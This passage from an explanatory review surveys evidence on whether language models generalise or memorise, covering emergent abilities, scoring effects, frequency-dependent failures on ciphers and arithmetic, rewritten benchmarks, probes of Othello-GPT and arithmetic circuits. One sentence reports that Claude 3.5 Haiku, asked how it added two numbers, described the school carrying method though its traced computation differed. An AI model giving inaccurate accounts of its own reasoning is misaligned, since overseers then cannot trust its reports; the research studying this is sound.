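But larger models can memorise more, and memorisation can start suddenly too. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. A sudden rise in performance therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule or stored more answers.

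### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. When an answer counts only if every token is right, small gains on each token compound, as they do over the steps of a long solution. For example, if a model gets each of ten tokens right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

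| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest of these models would probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

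Many claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of those claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they counted the wrong tokens in the GPT-3 models' arithmetic instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

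Partial credit also has problems. Berti and colleagues give the example of answering 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, which gets only one digit wrong but is 7,000 too low. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute some of the reported emergent abilities, but they don't deny that such abilities could exist.

Their objection is about how an ability grows with model size, not whether the largest model has it. A model that correctly adds numbers it has never seen together has generalised, whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually with size.

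### Loss thresholds and lucky runs

Some jumps in ability remain even when scoring gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which means they gave the right token a typical probability of 11%. For the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers.

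This is evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, but it also weakens the argument that size, not data, produces the ability, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU because of more training text and better filtering. The extra text may well have contained more of the material MMLU tests.

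Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) found that luck can determine whether a jump appears. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models had hints marking each digit's position and wrote their answers backwards, which makes carrying easier. At each model size, the researchers trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

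At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

This split matters more than the jump for the question of a data ceiling. The training data contained no 40-digit sums, yet models of the same size, trained on the same data, differed in whether they could do them. The data did not determine the answer, as with Reizinger's strings of a's and b's. Size still mattered, because one-layer models failed on the longer sums even when they were perfect on familiar lengths. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) likewise describes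 a retrieval task that no transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers.

Zhao and colleagues also reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some of the models scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump in MMLU scores may therefore partly reflect learning the answer format rather than suddenly learning subjects such as law or history.

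### Examples in the prompt

In 2024, Lu and colleagues explained this differently, proposing that larger models had become better at in-context learning. The tests that Wei and colleagues collected often put a few worked examples in the prompt. As Berti and colleagues recount, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. These two tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the grammar of nonsense words. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions could do many tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that models without this fine-tuning could do with examples.

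Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, fine-tuned 90 models to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models' scores correlated with the original models' scores when the originals were given examples in the prompt. They concluded that pre-training data limit both kinds of model. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a task that was difficult for any reason would lower both scores.

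In-context learning also goes beyond memorisation. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a Llama model the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12, having picked up the rule of adding one to the sum. They think the prompt directs a model to relevant patterns from its training, and the model extrapolates from them. On this account, a model can produce something new, but a person has to point out the generalisation by choosing the examples. They accept that their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply what it had learned when the prompt ruled out help from those patterns.

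Lu's finding that models barely beat guessing without worked examples in the prompt is no longer true of leading models. Reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to work through problems in writing, don't need such examples. Berti and colleagues mention OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions.

High scores don't show why these models succeed, since their developers train them on many similar problems. Abdulsalam's string-rewriting model is better evidence that a person needn't always demonstrate the method, because it found its shortcuts through reward. But reward training also makes the original argument from emergence harder to apply, because a model's skill at mathematics is no longer a surprising by-product of size if its developer rewarded it for solving mathematics problems.

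### Counting combinations of skills

A more informative test would use tasks so numerous that the training data can't contain examples of them all. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) pointed out that combinations of skills are this numerous. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion combinations of four (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24) and about 8 trillion combinations of five. If a model succeeds on a large share of combinations chosen at random, its success can't all come from examples of those combinations in the training data. They compare this to Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus.

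Their theory also explains why larger models might get better at combining skills. It assumes that understanding a piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn independently at random. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of pieces and a model about ten times larger makes mistakes on 5%. If we join the pieces in random pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the joined pieces. Each joined piece contains random pairs of skills, just as each original piece did random single skills. The theory's guarantee for the larger model on pairs of skills is therefore the same as for the smaller model on single skills. Another tenfold increase in size extends this to combinations of four.

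The argument starts from the observation that larger models predict new text better, so it takes one kind of generalisation as given to derive another. The assumption that skills occur independently is also doubtful, because skills cluster in real text. A legal argument may use several kinds of logical inference but few metaphors, and a love poem the reverse. Because unusual combinations of skills are rare, a model could fail on all of them with little increase in its average loss.

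Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, directly tested whether models can combine skills. They listed 101 skills that appear in Wikipedia, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model had to illustrate a random set of skills in a short passage on a random topic. The limit was one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so the model could not give each skill its own sentence.

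One task required a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4's duellist calls the fight a dance and says his victory is as certain as the fall of an object. He reasons that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and insists that only uneven ground could defeat him. The passage was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it.

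The strictest version of the test left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the passage named. GPT-4 earned full marks on 48% of sets of four skills, 12% of sets of five and 8% of sets of six, counting the best of three attempts at each. The other models all scored zero on sets of four. GPT-4 also graded the passages, though the researchers checked samples of its grades.

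Counting alone can't show that these combinations were new. The remaining 84 skills and 100 topics give about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, while Yu and colleagues put the number of sentences in a large public collection of training text at up to 50 billion. They therefore estimated how often a given combination would occur in that collection:

expected number of examples = (frequency of a skill)ᵏ × frequency of the topic × number of sentences

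where k is the number of skills. With average frequencies of at most 0.0144 for a skill and 0.0022 for a topic, the result is about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. At most about 7% of the combinations of five would then have an example in the text. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, they would account for only 7 of its 12 percentage points. For six skills, examples would account for almost none of its 8%.

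This calculation also multiplies the frequencies as if the skills were independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Suppose that once a passage contains two of the skills, each further one is twice as likely. The estimate for five skills then rises from 7% to 54%, more than enough to account for all of GPT-4's successes. The estimate for six skills rises to only 1.6%, so most of the successes would still be new. If each further skill were four times as likely, that estimate would reach 25% and the argument would fail for six skills too. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may have been much larger than the public collection.

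The result for six skills is still better evidence of generalisation than a sudden rise in a score, because training examples could explain it only if skills had a fairly strong tendency to appear together or if there were far more training text. Like SCAN, it concerns new combinations of familiar skills, not skills the model had never seen.

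## Tests of large models on rare, reworded and unseen problems

Yu and colleagues had to estimate how often a combination of skills appears in training text because OpenAI has not published the text it used to train GPT-4. When a developer does publish the text, researchers can count how often a number or fact appears in it and check whether the model does better on the more common ones. They can also change a familiar problem and see whether the model still solves it.

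### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They counted how often each first number appears in the model's 800 gigabytes of training text, then compared accuracy for the most common tenth of these numbers with accuracy for the rarest tenth.

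With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the training text.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points. They make no causal claim, however, and common numbers may be easier to multiply. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text, and people also find them easy to multiply. The gap disappeared when the rule was very simple. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J did this almost perfectly for both common and rare numbers.

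*Pythia* (2023), a study of models of different sizes trained on the same text, found the link between frequency and accuracy in its larger models and called it emergent. The smallest models may have got too little right for frequency to make a difference. Leading models are now too good at two-digit multiplication for it to be a useful test of this link.

### Common and rare facts

Frequency matters more directly for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

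Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, so the researchers checked how well people answered the questions when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents made the difference.

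This is weak evidence about whether models can learn rules, because nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from a rule. But it shows how sparse data limit factual knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights, several thousand times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts.

More recent results make that estimate look too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that leading models had stored nearly all of them but could not always recall them. When models reasoned in writing before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. This helped most with rare facts and reversed questions, such as asking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models may also still fail to store facts that appear in only a few obscure documents.

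### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared tasks that need the same skills but differ in how often they appear on the web. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences with each of these shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other shift.

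The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on several pairs of tasks. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the other formula has no special use.

| First task | Accuracy | Second task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
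| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort numbers upwards | 82% | Sort numbers downwards | 80% |

The two ways of sorting numbers serve as a control, because web pages mention them about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well on both. By contrast, web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

Difficulty doesn't explain these gaps well, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. Memorised answers don't explain them well either, because the web is unlikely to contain coded versions of the test sentences. GPT-4 must have learned a way to decode new sentences, but it had apparently learned this separately for each common shift instead of learning one rule for any shift, so it could not generalise to new shifts.

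GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. With a shift of 13, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The same researchers later tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9%, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with the same letter, it also did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

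The letter-joining result shows why a frequency effect doesn't prove memorisation. o1 did both tasks almost perfectly, but the rare one took more work. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, though they know the order of the letters. A model may do better on common cases because it has stored the answers, because those cases are easier, or because it has had more practice at using a rule.

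Instructions can also get a model to use a procedure it doesn't use by default. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) automatically generated prompts that describe a strategy for a task. These prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained how to wrap around at the end of the alphabet.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on ordinary tasks and on versions that changed one assumption. One changed task was to add in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12, meaning one nine and two ones. Another was to predict what a Python program would do if the language numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero. The models consistently did worse on the changed versions.

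McCoy and colleagues see this as another effect of frequency, since text contains far more base-10 sums than base-9 sums. A lower score shows that a model's skill depends partly on the usual assumption, but not that the model only recites answers, because people who understand number bases also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar one. To judge how unusual a model's drop in accuracy is, researchers need to compare it with people's drop on the same problems.

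Models still have trouble with broader "what if" questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on working out the long-term consequences of imagined changes to the world. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical questions, where the consequences often follow from stable mechanisms. "What if" questions are much more open-ended than addition, so the errors may come from the difficulty of the questions and not from the models' reliance on familiar facts.

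### Rewritten school mathematics

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems, so later models may have trained on them. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created a test called GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of these problems and making 50 variants of each with changed names and numbers. They reported that the 25 models they tested scored consistently lower on the variants than on the originals, and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

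Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the models. One problem is that a model's score on 100 originals varies by chance, typically by about four points if it has an 80% chance of solving each one. Adding variants makes the score on variants more precise but not the score on the originals. The 50 variants of one problem also aren't 50 independent tests, because they share its difficulty.

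The new analysis therefore gave each problem its own baseline. If p is the chance that a model answers correctly, the analysis assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = problem's baseline + b × variant + c × size of the numbers

where "variant" is 1 for a rewritten problem and 0 for an original. A negative b means that rewriting makes a problem harder. The size of the numbers is the sum of their logarithms, which grows by one for each extra digit.

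Without the last term, b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had said the range did not increase significantly. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

The remaining failures had different causes. One small model, phi-2, stopped doing worse on variants when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, improved when the examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

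This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't prove that rewriting had no effect on the other 12 models. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily be statistically insignificant. The re-analysis also left out OpenAI's models and the variants that added irrelevant information. All of its models were old and had fewer than 30 billion weights, so neither study provides much evidence about the best current models.

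A more direct check for contamination is to write new problems of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, which suggests that training on the old ones had inflated their GSM8K scores. Others, including the leading models of the time, scored about the same on both sets.

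### Which documents contribute to an answer

In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, the method that Dai and colleagues later applied to grammar, to estimate which training documents affected the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Factual answers depended on documents that contained the fact, while answers to reasoning questions depended on many documents, including ones that showed how to carry out a similar calculation with different numbers.

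If this is right, the models had learned procedures from examples and were not just looking up answers. But the method often misses relevant documents. Sindlinger and colleagues note that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. The method could also miss a document containing the answer to a reasoning question. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training documents, so that document may not have been in the sample.

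Influence scores in large models may largely reflect surface features. A document full of equations might score highly because it looks like the question, even if the model learned nothing about the method from it. Dai and colleagues checked their scores by retraining, which would be expensive for models of this size.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes how a model can seem competent on a single test but fail after small changes to the questions. For example, GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old models, could solve many standard puzzles about what another person believes, but were much less reliable when researchers altered the puzzles slightly.

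*Humanity's First Exam*, the November 2026 test of easy questions, tests current models for the same weakness. Kelly and colleagues arranged its questions in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. They wrote the originals themselves, so a model could not have learned the answers from the web. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

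Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the five best models could solve every family of problems when given several tries, but solved only about 86% of families consistently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, solving 92.4% consistently. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved with several tries exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

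Some of this gap would exist even if rewording made no difference. The best models are right roughly 97% of the time on a single try, and a model with 97% accuracy would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time if its errors were independent. The gap therefore measures general unreliability, and perhaps only part of it comes from sensitivity to wording or layout. Both are problems for someone who wants to automate a task.

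The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because it included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. The best models' remaining weakness on this exam is therefore mostly in reading pictures, not in following rules stated in words.

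Such tests also become outdated quickly. SimpleBench has over 200 trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested.

### One test does not predict another

Success on one unfamiliar test is weak evidence of success on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others. The table shows the accuracy of two models fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50% on these tests.

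| Test | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A researcher would conclude from SciTail alone that OPT generalises better, but from PAWS alone that it doesn't generalise at all.

The researchers also tracked each model during fine-tuning. Models that improve on the training task tend to improve on other tests too, so the researchers first predicted each test score from performance on the training task. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it scored below the prediction on the other test. The result could differ between models even for the same two tests, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models.

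Boglioni and colleagues studied only one type of task, using open models much weaker than today's best. They also could not rule out that the test questions were in the pre-training data. Still, their results are a good reason not to describe a model as "generalising out-of-distribution" based on a single test.

### What behaviour can establish

If a model solves a problem but fails on a reworded version, its success depended on something about the original's form. This follows only if the two versions are equally hard. The comparison of ciphers meets this condition fairly well, but the comparison of common and rare numbers does not, and some GSM-Symbolic variants were harder because they used larger numbers. Repeated tries are also necessary because a model that sometimes fails on the original may fail on the variant by chance.

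A model's success on a problem is evidence of generalisation only if the problem was new to it. To make sure of this, researchers can write new questions and keep them private, or search the training text if it is public. But a new question may still be of a very familiar kind. GPT-4 could decode sentences in a common cipher, even though it had almost certainly never seen those sentences in code, but it could not handle a cipher that shifted each letter by two places.

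Even perfect answers to new questions leave some uncertainty about how a model produces them. A model with 25 separate procedures, one for each possible shift, would decode shift ciphers in English as well as a model with a single rule that works for any shift. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by testing them on an invented alphabet with 30 letters or by examining their internal activity.

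## Looking inside networks for structure or memorised patterns

To find out how a network produces its answers, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Reading information out of the activations is easiest but gives the weakest evidence. Changing them and checking whether the output changes gives stronger evidence, and tracing the whole calculation gives the strongest.

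### Probes, edits and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, it might receive the activations for "run" in a sentence and predict whether "run" is a noun or a verb there. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech. But a flexible probe trained on many labelled examples could do well by memorising that "table" is usually a noun.

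Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave every word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated

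selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations. It did almost as well on the real task as the largest probe, which could also memorise nearly all the random labels. The largest probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence about the network than the linear probe's.

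Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations to represent something else and check whether the output changes to match. Deleting information is harder to interpret than replacing it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction (one weighted combination of activations) does not test whether the network needs the information. The network may still hold another copy, which a newly trained probe could find.

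A circuit is the set of parts in a network that carry out a particular calculation. Researchers can explain nearly the whole calculation in only a few networks, including the small one that adds numbers by rotation. In larger models, they can usually explain only some of the steps.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of random legal Othello moves. In Othello, a player must place a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

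To check that their Othello model had not just stored games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised sequences can't explain its success. But it could still have learned surface statistics, and because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, some boards from the excluded games could also have appeared in training.

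Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe of this kind might have worked out the board itself rather than read it from the network. That seems unlikely, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves.

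The edits are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could therefore apply what it had learned to positions with zero probability in training, though only because the researchers had edited those positions into its activations. The network's internal record of the board counts as learned structure because it matches the board and the network uses it to predict moves.

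Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe that reads colours has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do this with a weighted sum. Linear probes were about 75% accurate when trained to read colours, and 99.6% accurate when trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty".

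Researchers could also flip a disc by adding the direction for "mine" to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per position. This makes it even less likely that the probe, rather than the network, was computing the board state. The earlier failure of linear probes also shows that a network may contain a structure in a form that researchers haven't thought to look for.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the result is not specific to one network.

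### Many local rules

Finding a representation of the board inside the network does not show how the network computes it. An ordinary program would start from the opening position and update it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do this, but Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network instead combines many small rules, or heuristics, each covering a few squares. For example, one neuron becomes active if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have captured that line. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on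 the board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they looked for up to four yes-or-no questions about the board whose answers would predict its activity. In one layer, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then took one pattern on the board that makes a particular move legal and switched off the neurons that matched it. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The network clearly uses these rules, but it must also have other ways to find legal moves.

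The network may use a shortcut late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished working out the state of the board. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so it may not need the whole board to find them. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves as expected, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

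The rules it has learned are also not exact. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. This probability stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, whereas a program that followed the rules would give illegal moves none.

The training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time. The best probes of this version misclassified 9.4% of board squares. Cao and colleagues recount an experiment by Keyon Vafa and others in which it predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. Championship games are narrower than random ones because experts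 avoid bad moves. But there were also only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from narrowness.

The network's record of the board counts as learned structure, even if the network computes it with a large set of small rules. Its method of updating that record matches the rules of Othello less well, because those rules are the same everywhere on the board and the network appears to have learned them separately for different squares. Still, only about a thousand line patterns can make a move legal, and vastly more games are possible, so a network with a separate rule for each pattern could play almost any new game. It would fail only on patterns that were missing from its training, much as GPT-4 failed on rare ciphers.

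Separate rules may also be close to the best solution for this kind of network. One contributor to the discussion of Lin's report argued that a transformer has to check every square anyway, so a general rule might not be more efficient than many specific ones.

Some networks look ahead as well as applying rules about the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela represents good moves it could make later in the game. In some positions, these representations are crucial to the move it chooses now.

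### How language models add

Language models were not designed to do arithmetic, so their methods are a useful test of what pre-training on text can produce. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities captured most of what the models used to represent a number a: the number itself, and its position on four circles,

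cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line and circles together form a kind of helix. To add 27 and 48, a model can move seven tenths of the way around the circle for T = 10 and then another eight tenths, which ends at 5, the last digit of 75. On the circle for T = 100, the same method ends at 75. This procedure is close to the one in the small addition network, though nobody trained these models specifically to add.

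To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, such as 31 + 48. They then replaced the activations for 31 with a helix for 27 and measured how much this raised the score for 75, the answer to 27 + 48. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted all the real activations for 27. A standard statistical summary of the activations, also with nine quantities, raised it by 6.13. As a control much like Hewitt and Liang's, they also tried a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order, which had no such effect.

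The helix did worse than the statistical summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. An orderly representation also doesn't guarantee correct answers. GPT-J, the same model that added common numbers more accurately than rare ones, got only 80.5% of the sums right.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They identified the parts that do arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of performance by their measure. Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to give correct answers, and 91% of the most important neurons followed simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range.

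No such neuron can solve 226 − 68 alone, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron boosts answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one part of the circle for T = 10, and a neuron that favours a range of answers responds to one part of the line or the circle for T = 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also helped explain the activity of individual neurons. The helix could therefore be the representation that many simple neurons share. The remaining dispute is whether the way these neurons combine counts as an algorithm.

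In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified replacement for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and traced how these parts affected one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the answer at around 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Singh and colleagues note that such replacements are hard to check in large language models because researchers don't know the true features in advance, whereas for Othello they do.

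This method combines memorisation and structure. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and a model can memorise their sums and use them in all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. Children learn to add in much the same way, but they also learn to repeat the step for each column. A model with only these paths could not do that, so it could not add much longer numbers.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

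A network can predict accurately without having learned the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

The simulations followed Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

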